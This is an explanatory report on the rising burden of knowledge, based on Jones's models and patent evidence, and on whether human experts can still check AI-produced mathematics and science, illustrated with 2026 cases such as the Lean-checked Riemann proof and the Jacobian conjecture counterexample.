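# The rising burden of knowledge and whether humans can verify AI research

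## The argument that humans are losing the ability to check AI research

The burden of knowledge is the growing amount a person must learn before they can add to a field. Economists use the term to explain why researchers train longer and specialize more narrowly than their predecessors did. The people who judge new results carry the same burden as the people who produce them, and this matters more now that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do research. Whether humans can still check that research depends partly on how much any human can know.

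The question became pressing in 2026. In September, Terence Tao published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). In it, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, acknowledged that AI can solve major open problems in many areas of the subject. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, by the count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about functions that govern how the prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof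 is some 17 million lines of code and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In medicine, *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) describes SPARK, a system from Cologne in which a language model formed hypotheses about tissue samples and wrote the code to measure them. It also cites rentosertib, an AI-generated drug candidate, which it describes as approaching phase 3 testing after a positive phase 2 trial.

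### Verification, understanding and trust

To verify a result is to establish that it is correct without relying on its producer's word. Someone who accepts a finding because a good laboratory published it is trusting the source, and has not examined the finding itself. Such trust is often reasonable, and scientists form most of their beliefs this way.

A single release can invite both attitudes. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company took responsibility for the correctness of proofs that its system had generated, which gives readers a reason to trust the company. It also helped write the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language), so readers can run the check themselves. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) compiled all 175,187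 modules of Alpöge's code and ran the proof through checking programs that other people had written independently. He launched the checks with Claude Code, a tool made by Alpöge's employer, so only the checking programs were independent.

A mathematician who believes the theorem after reading Sutherland's page is still relying on trust, now in Sutherland and the checking programs. Almost nobody checks results personally, so it is more useful to think of verification as something a community does. A community has verified a result when some people who do not depend on its producer have checked it and others could repeat the check. The worry about AI research is about whether communities can do this.

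Checking that a result holds is different from understanding why it holds well enough to explain, adapt and reuse it. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) draw a similar distinction between a logical proof, which a mechanical procedure can check without any grasp of the argument, and an intelligible proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can communicate and build on. They argue that the two used to come together because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first seeing some of the ideas that made the theorem true. AI systems have weakened that link. The opposite separation is older. William Thurston's geometrization theorem for a class of three-dimensional spaces became a standard example of a major insight whose published proofs were too incomplete to settle the matter.

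Proofs can be verified in the same form but understood to very different degrees. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three results that came with Lean code, ordered by how "digested" they were. The first was a human-readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow. The second was a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations whose strategy was clear but whose text still needed proper writing. The last, the Riemann proof, existed only as code. Perhaps nobody understands it, but that would not settle whether anyone has verified it.

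Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, warn that researchers who work through a long exchange with an AI system can mistake familiarity with a line of reasoning for understanding it. Even a result that people have both verified and understood may be worth little, so *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) treats valuation, the judgement of whether work matters, as a separate task that requires its own evidence.

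### What checking involves for a proof, a design and a finding

A competent reader can in principle check a proof line by line, without a laboratory, because everything that bears on its correctness is in the argument. Some mathematical claims also come with a certificate, a short object that lets anyone confirm them quickly. For example, Euler conjectured that a fifth power can never be the sum of four fifth powers of positive whole numbers. In 1966 two mathematicians refuted this by publishing one equation: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. However hard the equation was to find, anyone can check it with a calculator, without knowing number theory.

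Most theorems have no such shortcut, so a person must read the proof or a proof assistant must check it. Expert readers can ask the proof's producer for help. While preparing OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, a set of answers to research problems posed as a test for AI, the company's staff took experts' comments and asked the model to expand or clarify parts of its proofs to make them easier to verify. A proof assistant needs no such clarification, but it checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement it is given. People still have to confirm that this statement, called the specification, matches the theorem they had in mind.

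People can check a design, such as a protein, a chip or a computer program, by building it and seeing whether it does its job, but a pass covers only the conditions they tried. In one narrow test, SPARK ran each piece of generated code on ten small samples from a tissue slide to see whether it executed and how long it took, and the model could revise failing code up to three times. This filters out broken programs but cannot show that a working program measures the right thing. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, lists code that runs without error but implements the wrong algorithm among the common failures.

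One large advantage of designs is that people can validate them once and then rely on them without rechecking every result. Lotz and Wenzel give the example of a laboratory analyzer, which technicians validate against reference standards. This works because the machine's task is fixed and the standards represent it. An AI agent that works on research questions gets a different task each time, and Lotz and Wenzel regard validating such a system as an open problem.

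An empirical finding is a claim drawn from data, such as that a drug lengthens lives or that a gene raises the risk of a disease. Close reading can expose a bad inference, but it cannot show that the measurements were sound or that the pattern would appear again. Reproduction, or rerunning the original code on the original data, catches errors in the analysis. Replication tests the finding again with new data or a new experiment. The standard for an adequate test depends on the field. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, contrasts the mathematical consistency and repeatable experiments of physics with the laboratory tests of biology and the clinical trials of medicine. Empirical research has no equivalent of a proof assistant's check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) borrows ideas from formal mathematics to make research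 papers easier to inspect, but acknowledges that formal proof is not available outside mathematics.

The scarce resource for checking research therefore varies. For a long informal proof, it is the attention of the few people who can follow it. For a drug, it may be patients, laboratory space and years of waiting, which would stay scarce even if every physician were an expert on the compound.

### Four premises and a conclusion

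The case for pessimism runs as follows.

1. Experts take longer to reach the frontier of their field, and each covers less of it.
2. Checking a result takes expertise across everything the result draws on.
3. AI systems produce results faster, and across more fields at once, than the available experts can check.
4. No other check can replace expert judgement.

So humans are losing the ability to verify AI research.

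A little arithmetic shows how the premises work together. Suppose that one expert commands a share *b* of a discipline's knowledge at the frontier, and that a result draws on a share *B*. Checking it then takes at least *B/b* experts. If one person commands 2 percent of the discipline and the result draws on 10 percent, the minimum is five people; if specialization cuts each person's share to 1 percent, the minimum is ten. Now let AI systems produce *R* such results a year, let each expert need *h* hours per result, and let *H* be all the hours that experts can give to checking in a year. Checking keeps pace only while

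*R* × (*B/b*) × *h* ≤ *H*.

Narrower expertise lowers *b*. The number of checkers needed depends on the ratio *B/b* because together they must cover everything a result draws on. Without that requirement, a single reader might be enough. Faster production raises *R*, and work that spans several fields raises *B*. Under the fourth premise, only expert hours can count on the right-hand side.

The formula overestimates the checkers in one respect, since it assumes that five specialists who each approve their own part have approved the whole. Lotz and Wenzel point out that when an AI system is built from separately validated modules, the combination of the modules remains unvalidated. A team of specialists has the same problem wherever an argument passes from one person's field into another's.

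The inequality can fail in practice through a shortage of time or a shortage of competence. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "temporal asymmetry" for the first problem, in which AI output arrives in moments but takes days to evaluate. More reviewers, or more patience, would ease it. They use "cognitive gap" for cases where evaluation requires more expertise and attention than are available, and they think this gap is worst when material lies outside a researcher's field or combines several disciplines. Additional hours from the same people do little to close it. Premise 3 mostly concerns time, while the first two concern competence, and a remedy for one shortage may not help with the other.

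*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) quantifies the third premise. It starts from measurements showing that the length of task AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months. Over five years that makes roughly 8 to 15 doublings, and if human capacity to verify stays constant, the gap between output and checking grows by a factor of about 250 to 30,000. This range is weak evidence, because longer tasks are not the same as more results and the constant human capacity is an assumption. Capacity would rise if software or other AI systems let people check more per hour. The forecast therefore assumes most of what premise 4 asserts, as does the argument as a whole. Even if experts are narrow, results are broad and production is fast, humans could still verify AI research if some other reliable check existed.

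### Who holds these premises and who rejects them

No one author states the whole argument, which this report reconstructs from several literatures. The first premise comes from the economist Benjamin Jones, whose model of how researchers train does not cover the checking of results. Celik and Al-Hashimi come closest to stating the rest. They hold that work spanning several disciplines strains the people who must evaluate it, that AI mathematics is produced faster than the community can audit it, and that automation "cannot confer verification" without human experts. They do not draw the argument's conclusion, because they think researchers can manage the backlog by recording what remains unchecked and settling it before any decision depends on it.

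The third premise is the most widely shared. Cory-Wright asserts it for science in general. Checking is also the scarce resource in economic models by Christian Catalini and colleagues and by Achim (2026) in *The Verification Bottleneck*. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* adds a version of the fourth premise limited to the present, that automated checkers still miss many serious errors. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* accepts the imbalance but argues that it can be changed, since authors could break their arguments into parts that are easier to inspect.

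Lotz and Wenzel write that humans can check AI results "only to a very limited extent", which is close to the argument's conclusion. But they reject the fourth premise for cases where someone can say in advance what a correct result looks like and test for it automatically.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disputes the second premise insofar as it requires one person to understand everything. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), published on the blog Proofs and Prompts, he replies that a "village of mathematicians" can interpret what no individual absorbs. The most direct denial of the fourth premise is *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and its main mathematics library. They certified Alpöge's proof as correct one day after its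 release and looked forward to the work of explaining its ideas.

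## Why experts train longer and cover less

The first premise, that experts train longer and cover less, comes from Benjamin Jones's work on economic growth. The share *b* in the arithmetic above is a variable in his model.

Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, starts from the observation that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge, which keeps moving. One generation can hand its machines and buildings to the next, but every newcomer has to learn what earlier generations knew, at a limited speed and in a limited lifetime. As the stock of knowledge grows, newcomers can study for longer or specialize in a narrower field, and narrower experts need partners. In Jones's example, the microprocessor, Ted Hoff had the idea and developed the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. The project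 began to lag, and they needed Federico Faggin to supply the missing knowledge.

### The circle of knowledge

Jones pictures knowledge as a circle with a circumference of 1. One stretch might be electronics, another biochemistry, another economics. At any given time knowledge is equally deep all the way round, and *D* stands for that depth. A person who wants to innovate chooses a starting point and a distance *b* from it, and must learn everything along that stretch. The amount to learn is *b* times *D*, and the education costs

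*E* = (*bD*)^ε

The positive exponent ε sets how fast the cost rises with the amount learned. If ε is 2, learning twice as much costs four times as much.

Suppose that the depth of knowledge, *D*, is 100 units and that a researcher can learn 10 of them with a given effort. The researcher's breadth, *b*, is then 0.10, or a tenth of the circle. If *D* doubles to 200, the same effort covers only a twentieth, so breadth halves. To go on covering a tenth, the researcher would have to learn 20 units, which takes four times the effort when ε is 2.

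*As Science Evolves*, Jones's 2011 paper, describes the same limit in terms of reading. A person with time to read *Q* papers knows *Q/N* of the *N* existing papers, so this share shrinks as fast as the literature grows. If the literature grew by 4 percent a year, the share would halve in about 18 years. This exaggerates the problem because nobody needs to read every paper to work at the frontier.

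In the model, ideas come to innovators at random, and each idea requires knowledge of a stretch of length *k*. An innovator whose own stretch has length *b* can carry out the idea alone if *k* is no longer than *b*, which has probability *F*(*b*). Otherwise the innovator needs partners, and the team size is *k/b* rounded up, just as *B/b* gave the number of checkers. If all lengths between 0 and 1 are equally likely, *F*(*b*) equals *b*, so halving *b* from 0.10 to 0.05 cuts the share of ideas that one person can carry out from 10 percent to 5 percent.

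Effort does not stay fixed in the full model, because people choose how much education to buy. Broader knowledge makes an innovator more productive, so education is worth paying for, and its cost settles at a constant share of what the innovator expects to earn over a lifetime. As the economy grows, incomes rise and spending on education rises with them. Knowledge may also deepen as the economy becomes more productive. Jones links the two by *D* = *X*^δ, where *X* is productivity and δ sets how fast depth follows it. Putting these pieces together gives the growth rate of breadth,

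*g*_b = (1/ε − δ) × *g*

where *g* is the growth rate of the economy. Expertise narrows only if δ is greater than 1/ε.

For example, suppose ε is again 2 and productivity doubles. Spending on education also doubles, which buys about 1.41 times as much knowledge. If δ is 1, the depth of knowledge doubles and each person's breadth falls by 29 percent. If δ is 0.25, depth rises by only 19 percent and each person covers more of the circle than before. So knowledge can accumulate without making experts narrower if education grows fast enough.

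In Jones's model, innovators in a growing economy get more education whether or not reaching the frontier takes more knowledge than before, so longer training is weak evidence that the burden of knowledge is rising. Jones puts more weight on the combination of longer training and narrower expertise, because if the burden had not grown, people who chose narrower fields should have needed less schooling.

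The pattern is different when fields are compared at a single moment. In fields with deeper knowledge, innovators should specialize more and work in larger teams, but training should take equally long in every field. If one field paid better than the rest, newcomers would enter it until the advantage disappeared, so lifetime incomes would be equal across fields. Spending on education would be equal too, because it is a constant share of income.

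The working paper derives six such predictions and then tests them. According to its abstract, the version that Jones (2009) published under the same title instead starts with six facts about inventors and then presents a model that shows how they can emerge together. The 2005 abstract predicts that educational attainment will not vary across fields, whereas the 2009 abstract reports that age at first invention varies little, which is closer to what he measured. The order matters because explaining known facts is weaker evidence for a model than predicting them, and the published abstract presents the model only as an explanation.

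### What patent records show

Jones used records of 2.9 million US patents from 1963 to 1999. The 2.1 million from 1975 onward name their inventors. The records do not include birth dates, so he looked up 224,152 inventors by name and zip code on a public birthday website and found a unique match for 56,281.

Among people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The rise appeared in 29 of 36 technological categories. The matched inventors, who make up about 7.5 percent of US inventors, are not a random sample. A patent shows a zip code only if the inventor has not yet assigned the rights to an employer or other owner, so everyone in the sample had worked independently at least once. Adjusting for the visible differences between them and other inventors barely changed the trend.

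Team size can be measured for all patents because it doesn't require inventors' birth dates. The average rose from 1.70 inventors in 1975 to 2.25 at the end of the period, and in the United States team size grew by 17 percent per decade. It rose in all 36 categories.

Specialization is harder to observe. Jones measured it by the probability that an inventor's next patent belongs to a different class from the last one, out of 414 classes. He counted only solo inventors, because a narrow specialist in a team can seem to change fields whenever the teammates do. He also counted only pairs of patent applications less than three years apart, since the records stop in 1999 and would otherwise miss many late switches. Between 1975 and 1993 the probability of a switch fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year, which he expresses as a 6 percent rise in specialization per decade. It fell in 34 of the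 36 categories, significantly in 20 of them. This is his most direct evidence of narrowing, but it covers only solo inventors at a time when more inventors were working in teams.

The comparison across fields also fits the model. In 30 of the 36 categories, including organic compounds and furniture, inventors were typically 29 at their first patent. Part of this uniformity must come from the window of ages 25 to 35, which keeps any average near 30, although Jones reports the same result for other windows. Team size varied much more, from 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs.

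He then estimated how much earlier knowledge each patent built on by counting the patents in its citation tree, which includes the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with larger trees had larger teams. Among patents with the deepest trees, an increase of one standard deviation in tree size was associated with about one more inventor, but with inventors who were at most 0.1 years older.

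### Later starts in science and mathematics

Jones (2005), in *Age and Great Invention*, collected the ages at which Nobel Prize winners in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics did their prize-winning work, and at which great inventors listed in technological almanacs made their inventions. The average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century. He compared them with athletes, whose sports have fixed rules and therefore no growing body of knowledge to master. The ages of track and field record breakers and baseball's most valuable players showed no upward trend.

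The population also aged over the century, and this alone could raise the average age at great achievement. If 50-year-olds become more numerous relative to 25-year-olds, they will account for a larger share of discoveries even if nobody's abilities have changed. Jones used a formula to separate the effect of an aging population from changes in innovative potential at each age. Let *p* be the share of the population at a given age and *x* the average innovative potential of people at that age. The probability that a great achievement comes from someone of that age is *px* divided by the sum of *px* over all ages. Population data supply *p*, so he could estimate how *x* had changed.

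He found that great innovators began their active careers at about 23 at the start of the century and about 31 at the end. They did not make up for the later start by becoming more productive after middle age. Finishing the PhD at an older age accounted for part of the delay.

In mathematics, Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) followed 48,851 researchers who published in ten leading journals over 64 years. The average age at a first paper in one of these journals rose significantly, as did the number of coauthors per article and the number of references in single-author articles. Mathematicians rarely need large laboratories, so shared equipment can hardly explain why they write together more often. The rise in age is harder to interpret, because there may be more to learn or more people may now be competing for the same pages.

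### The growing penalty for changing field

If knowledge deepens everywhere, an established researcher who moves to a new field has more to catch up on. Ryan Hill, Jones and four colleagues measured the disadvantage of such moves in a 2025 *Nature* paper. They scored each paper by how much the journals it cites differ from those the author cited before, from 0 for the same mix of journals to 1 for entirely new ones. An author who had always cited two journals equally would score 0.5 for a paper that cited one of them and one new journal equally.

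The further researchers moved from their previous work, the less likely they were to produce a high-impact paper, according to Jones (2026) in *AI in Research & Development*, a lecture to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. The decline was steeper in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and steeper again in the 2010s. The same was true of patents.

A paper's impact depends on its readers as well as its author's knowledge. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, gives two reasons why specialists receive more citations. They know the literature on their topic better, and they know the people who work on it, who may invite them into projects and cite them. A steeper penalty could therefore mean that fields have become harder to learn or that outsiders find it harder to get attention for their work. Either would keep researchers in narrow fields, but only the first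 is a burden of knowledge.

A cleaner test comes from mathematics, where the collapse of the Soviet Union came close to moving the frontier suddenly without changing anything else. A large body of Soviet work quickly became accessible to mathematicians elsewhere. Alnor summarizes a 2019 study by Teodoridis and colleagues that compared specialists, who had published in only one class of the standard subject classification, with generalists. The generalists were more productive and had more impact before the collapse, but the specialists did better afterward. Teodoridis and colleagues conclude that narrow expertise is more useful when new knowledge arrives fast, and breadth when it arrives slowly.

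This supports the idea that how narrowly it makes sense to specialize depends on the state of knowledge, and not only on academic custom. But the experiment was imperfect, because Soviet mathematicians also emigrated and competed for the same jobs. It also concerns the rewards for specialization, and doesn't show whether mathematicians became narrower or trained for longer. And the explanation depends on how fast knowledge arrives, whereas breadth in Jones's model depends on how much has accumulated.

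### When new theories replace old ones

The main theoretical objection to the burden of knowledge is that knowledge often does not accumulate. By the fifteenth century, astronomers using Ptolemy's Earth-centered system had to master an elaborate set of epicycles, extra loops that made the planets' predicted paths fit the observations. After Copernicus put the Sun at the center, his successors could improve the theory without learning most of this, just as chemists did not have to learn alchemy first.

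Jones allowed for this from the start by leaving the sign of δ open. If new ideas replace or simplify old ones, δ is negative, so depth falls as productivity rises and each generation can cover more of the circle than the last. He mentions Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions as a view of progress that would fit this case.

Physics offers some evidence that such relief happens. *Human Capital and Innovation* (Jones, 2022), a set of slides from a lecture course, compares ages at the PhD and at great achievement across the sciences during the early twentieth century, when quantum mechanics replaced much of the foundation of physics. Both ages fell in physics but not in the other sciences. This also supports Jones's theory, because a general change in degree requirements or academic hiring would have affected chemistry as well.

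Few scientific revolutions have made as much old knowledge unnecessary as Copernicus's did. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics a century after relativity, because it remains an excellent approximation at everyday speeds. Even when a revolution does replace an old theory, the people who make it usually have to know that theory well enough to show where it fails, so it is mostly their students who can skip learning it. Over the twentieth century as a whole, including the years when quantum mechanics was developed, scientists made their great achievements later and later in life.

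Experts can also keep their breadth without a revolution, as long as δ stays below 1/ε. Better teaching would help by reducing the time it takes to learn a given amount. Jones therefore treats the efficiency of education as a policy issue, although he expects physiology to limit it.

Tools also ease the burden of knowledge. A programmer can write new software without knowing how to design a chip, and a biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one. Such tools let people use others' knowledge without learning it, which reduces the range *k* that someone must know to produce an idea. Critics conclude that specialization speeds up discovery instead of slowing it down. They may well be right, but their objection is to what Jones says about growth, not to what he says about how much each expert knows, since a better microscope doesn't give a biologist a wider knowledge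 of physics.

The link to growth is in fact the most doubtful part of the theory. In Jones's model the long-run growth rate is

*g* = (1 − σ) / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε)) × *g*_L

where *g*_L is the growth rate of the population. The parameter σ measures how much researchers in the same specialty duplicate one another's work, χ how much existing knowledge helps them to find new ideas, and β how much breadth raises their productivity. The burden of knowledge enters through β(δ − 1/ε). With χ at 0.5, β and δ at 1 and ε at 2, the economy grows half as fast as it would if breadth held steady.

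But a low value of χ, meaning that researchers are running out of easy ideas, slows growth in the same way, and Jones accepts that the two explanations are hard to tell apart from productivity data alone. He also suggests that larger teams roughly account for a fall of about 50 percent in patents per US research worker since 1975. By his figures, though, larger teams would explain a fall of only about 30 percent, assuming that teams grew by 17 percent per decade for 25 years and each inventor patented as often as before.

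The first premise doesn't depend on whether narrower experts slow the economy, because covering a broad result takes the same number of them either way.

### Credentials, careers and larger teams

Training can lengthen for reasons unrelated to how much there is to learn. Employers may demand higher degrees because more applicants hold them. Young scientists may spend years in postdoctoral posts because there are too few permanent jobs, and funders may prefer applicants with long records. Some critics of the burden-of-knowledge explanation argue that decaying academic institutions explain the evidence just as well. In their view, an aging group of insiders distributes funding and rewards cautious, labor-intensive work, so authors get older, teams get larger and careers get narrower.

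Jones cites evidence that the age at which people earned doctorates rose in all major fields between 1967 and 1986, because students spent longer in their programs, and that postdoctoral posts became more common in the life sciences. A shortage of jobs would produce the same trends, so these standard statistics cannot settle whether the rising burden of knowledge caused them.

His patent data are more informative because the age at first patent rose among inventors whose patents belonged to companies, governments and private individuals alike, and queues for professorships should matter little to most of these people. The fall in ages in physics during the quantum revolution is also hard to explain by institutions alone. Together these findings make it unlikely that academic careers account for the whole delay, but they do not show how much of it is due to credentials and job queues. That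 matters for policy because universities and funders could shorten the queues but could do little about how much researchers need to learn.

Career incentives could also explain why researchers specialize. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* estimates that when a biomedical researcher's specialization rises by one standard deviation, each of their papers receives about 25 percent more citations. The benefit is smaller later in a career. A young scientist who needs citations to get a job has a reason to stay specialized even if a second field would be easy to learn.

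Alnor's own results complicate this picture, because in nearly a million biomedical publications, high citation counts were much more strongly associated with a team's experience in a topic than with its specialization. He defines specialization as the share of past work on the topic and experience as the amount of that work. A postdoc whose five papers all concern heart transplantation is more specialized in it than a professor with 25 such papers out of 50, but the professor has more experience. If experience is what matters, specialization helps mainly by giving researchers time to gain it, which is close to Jones's reasoning.

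Students may also pick up the habit of specializing from their teachers. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) found that scientists tend to resemble their main advisors in how readily they explore new fields. The resemblance is weaker when an advisor takes on a student later and when the age gap between them is wide. Specialists who train specialists could keep a discipline narrow even after the original reason for specializing has gone.

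Larger teams have many possible causes. Electronic communication makes it easier to work with distant colleagues, expensive instruments bring people together, and laboratories may have become more generous with authorship. One way to test these explanations is to measure how much a weak member hurts a team's performance. The harm should be limited if members mainly divide up the work or if some contribute little beyond their names, but a weak member should hold everyone back if each member supplies knowledge that the others lack.

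Lecture slides by Jones report such a test on 24 million journal articles and 3.9 million patents. The researchers estimated each person's productivity and tested which kind of average across a team's members best predicts the team's impact. For two people with productivities of 1 and 9, the ordinary average is 5. The geometric mean gives more weight to the weaker member and is 3, while the harmonic mean gives still more and is 1.8. The best estimates centered between the geometric and harmonic means, and weaker members had the greater influence in every field. Teams of specialists would be expected to show this pattern, and Jones compares them to string quartets, in which every player must be good. The result makes generous authorship an unlikely explanation for most of the growth in teams. Cheaper communication remains a possible explanation, because it would help specialists find one another.

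### Whether individuals have kept narrowing

Jones's evidence on solo inventors stops in 1993, and later studies of scientists disagree. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that researchers change topics more often than they used to, but they could still be covering less of their discipline. Alnor explains that the study links a scientist's own papers whenever they share a reference and treats each cluster of linked papers as one topic. Two topics can therefore be neighboring problems within the same specialty.

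By contrast, *The Longevity of Innovation* finds that the share of generalists declined over time in all ten disciplines shown, most clearly in the natural sciences. It sorts scientists into disciplines by the field of their first publication.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) ran the most careful recent test in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*. They sampled 47,959 articles published in six fields between 2010 and 2025, and measured breadth by how far apart topics lie in a classification of research. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by an estimated 37.3 percent, while the topics of the average paper moved slightly closer together. The range of the works that papers cited stayed the same or widened slightly.

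They also reconstructed the earlier publications of 1,754 randomly chosen authors. These researchers had not measurably narrowed their work, although the burden of knowledge predicts that they should have. After adjustment for field, career age and number of recent publications, breadth was 0.019 higher in 2019–2022 than in 2010–2014 (95 percent confidence interval −0.008 to 0.046). A decline at the pace Jones found among solo inventors would have been a change of roughly −0.04 on this scale, well outside the interval. The comparison is loose because a change of patent class and a distance between topics are different measures, but the result is evidence against rapid narrowing among established scientists in the past decade.

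This result doesn't prove that breadth held steady, because Nee and colleagues infer what a person knows from all of that person's papers, including those with coauthors. A statistician who joins a cardiology team and then an oncology team acquires a broad publication record without learning much cardiology or oncology. Jones measured only solo inventors to avoid this problem, which gets worse as teams grow. In a period when teams expanded by more than a third, publication records could have stayed equally broad while each author's own knowledge narrowed. The claim that experts cover less is therefore well supported for inventors who worked alone before 1993, plausible for scientists over the longer run, and unconfirmed for the years since 2010.

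Generative AI could change the trend by making unfamiliar fields easier to enter. Nee and colleagues looked for signs of this after 2022 and found that the measured breadth of individual authors was 0.033 higher in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2014. When they compared each author's last ten works instead of the last five years, the difference shrank by about half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, so part of it may only mean that people had published more. Across 83 subfields, recent changes were not clearly related to how much a subfield had already been using AI. Even a clear increase would have been hard to interpret, because a researcher who publishes in a new field with an AI system's help may depend on it for knowledge that a coauthor used to supply.

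## How much knowledge it takes to check a result

The second premise is that checking a result takes expertise in everything the result draws on. Jones's theory is about producing ideas, so the extension to reviewers below is not his. It assumes that a reviewer needs to know as much as the producer did.

Suppose a result draws on half of Jones's circle of knowledge, so its required breadth *B* is 0.5. If each reviewer has a breadth *b* of 0.2, checking the result takes three reviewers, because two cover only 0.4. If each has a breadth of 0.1, it takes five, and the number of joins between neighboring reviewers' parts rises from two to four. The two reviewers on either side of a join may both be unable to judge what happens there. If each join independently had a 5 percent chance of hiding an error, the chance of at least one hidden error would rise from about 10 percent to about 19 percent.

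Reviewers can protect the joins by overlapping, but narrow specialists have little breadth to spare. If neighbors must share a stretch of length *o*, the number of reviewers *n* has to satisfy

*n* ≥ (*B* − *o*) / (*b* − *o*)

With an overlap of 0.05, three reviewers of breadth 0.2 are still enough, but it now takes nine reviewers of breadth 0.1, so halving each person's breadth triples the panel. If reviewers must cover everything a result draws on, specialization therefore increases the number of reviewers needed by more than the ratio *B/b* suggests.

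### Why checking can be easier than finding

The main objection is that a checker is given the answer the producer had to search for. Suppose someone has 100 whole numbers and wants to know whether some of them add up to a given total. There are about 10³⁰ possible selections, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods are faster, but anyone can check a proposed selection with at most 99 additions.

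Such a selection is a certificate, like the equation that refuted Euler's conjecture about fifth powers. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check. A "no" answer can be harder to confirm, because nobody knows of a short certificate that would always prove that no selection gives the right total. Similarly, a single counterexample can refute a claim about all numbers, but a proof has to deal with every case.

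The comparison with NP is limited because it covers the number of steps in a check but not the knowledge a person needs to carry them out. Even a short proof can be understandable to very few people.

Both kinds of effort vary widely with the type of work. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a sudoku solution, a formalized proof and code that must pass a specific test as easy to verify. It lists a human-written proof, code that must fulfill a specification and the quality of an academic paper as hard to verify. The three cases below, ordered from least to most effort, show how much expertise checkers have needed in practice.

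### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced in a casual social media post that he had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebraic geometry. He had used Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to the Monash Lens article *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone in a small region around any point. The conjecture said that if the determinant is a constant other than zero, a single polynomial map will undo the original everywhere. Alpöge's map sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with coordinates

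(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so no other map can undo it. For the second point, *xy* is −3/2, so the formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 for the first coordinate. The other coordinates take a few more lines of arithmetic. The only other step is to check that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes only university calculus.

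Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Finding the map was harder, because more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel at once for the determinant to be constant. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map.

Independent checks followed almost immediately. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. *Jacobian conjecture solution*, by Quantum Calculus, offered a short program that readers could run themselves. Neither check required trusting Alpöge, his employer or the model.

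Explaining the counterexample took much more knowledge than checking it. Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three points map to the same point. Tao still had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step of the construction.

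For this result the second premise is false. However much mathematics Fable drew on to find the map, a checker needs algebra and calculus.

### The disproof of the unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, and Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better. He conjectured that the maximum can never grow much faster than *n*, meaning that if it is written as a power of *n*, the exponent approaches 1 as *n* increases. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's proof constructs sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

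This counterexample has no certificate, because no single set of points could refute a conjecture about what happens as *n* grows without limit. With a million points, for example, *n*^1.014 is only about 1.2 million pairs, fewer than an ordinary square grid provides. Checkers instead had to follow an argument that used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary integers.

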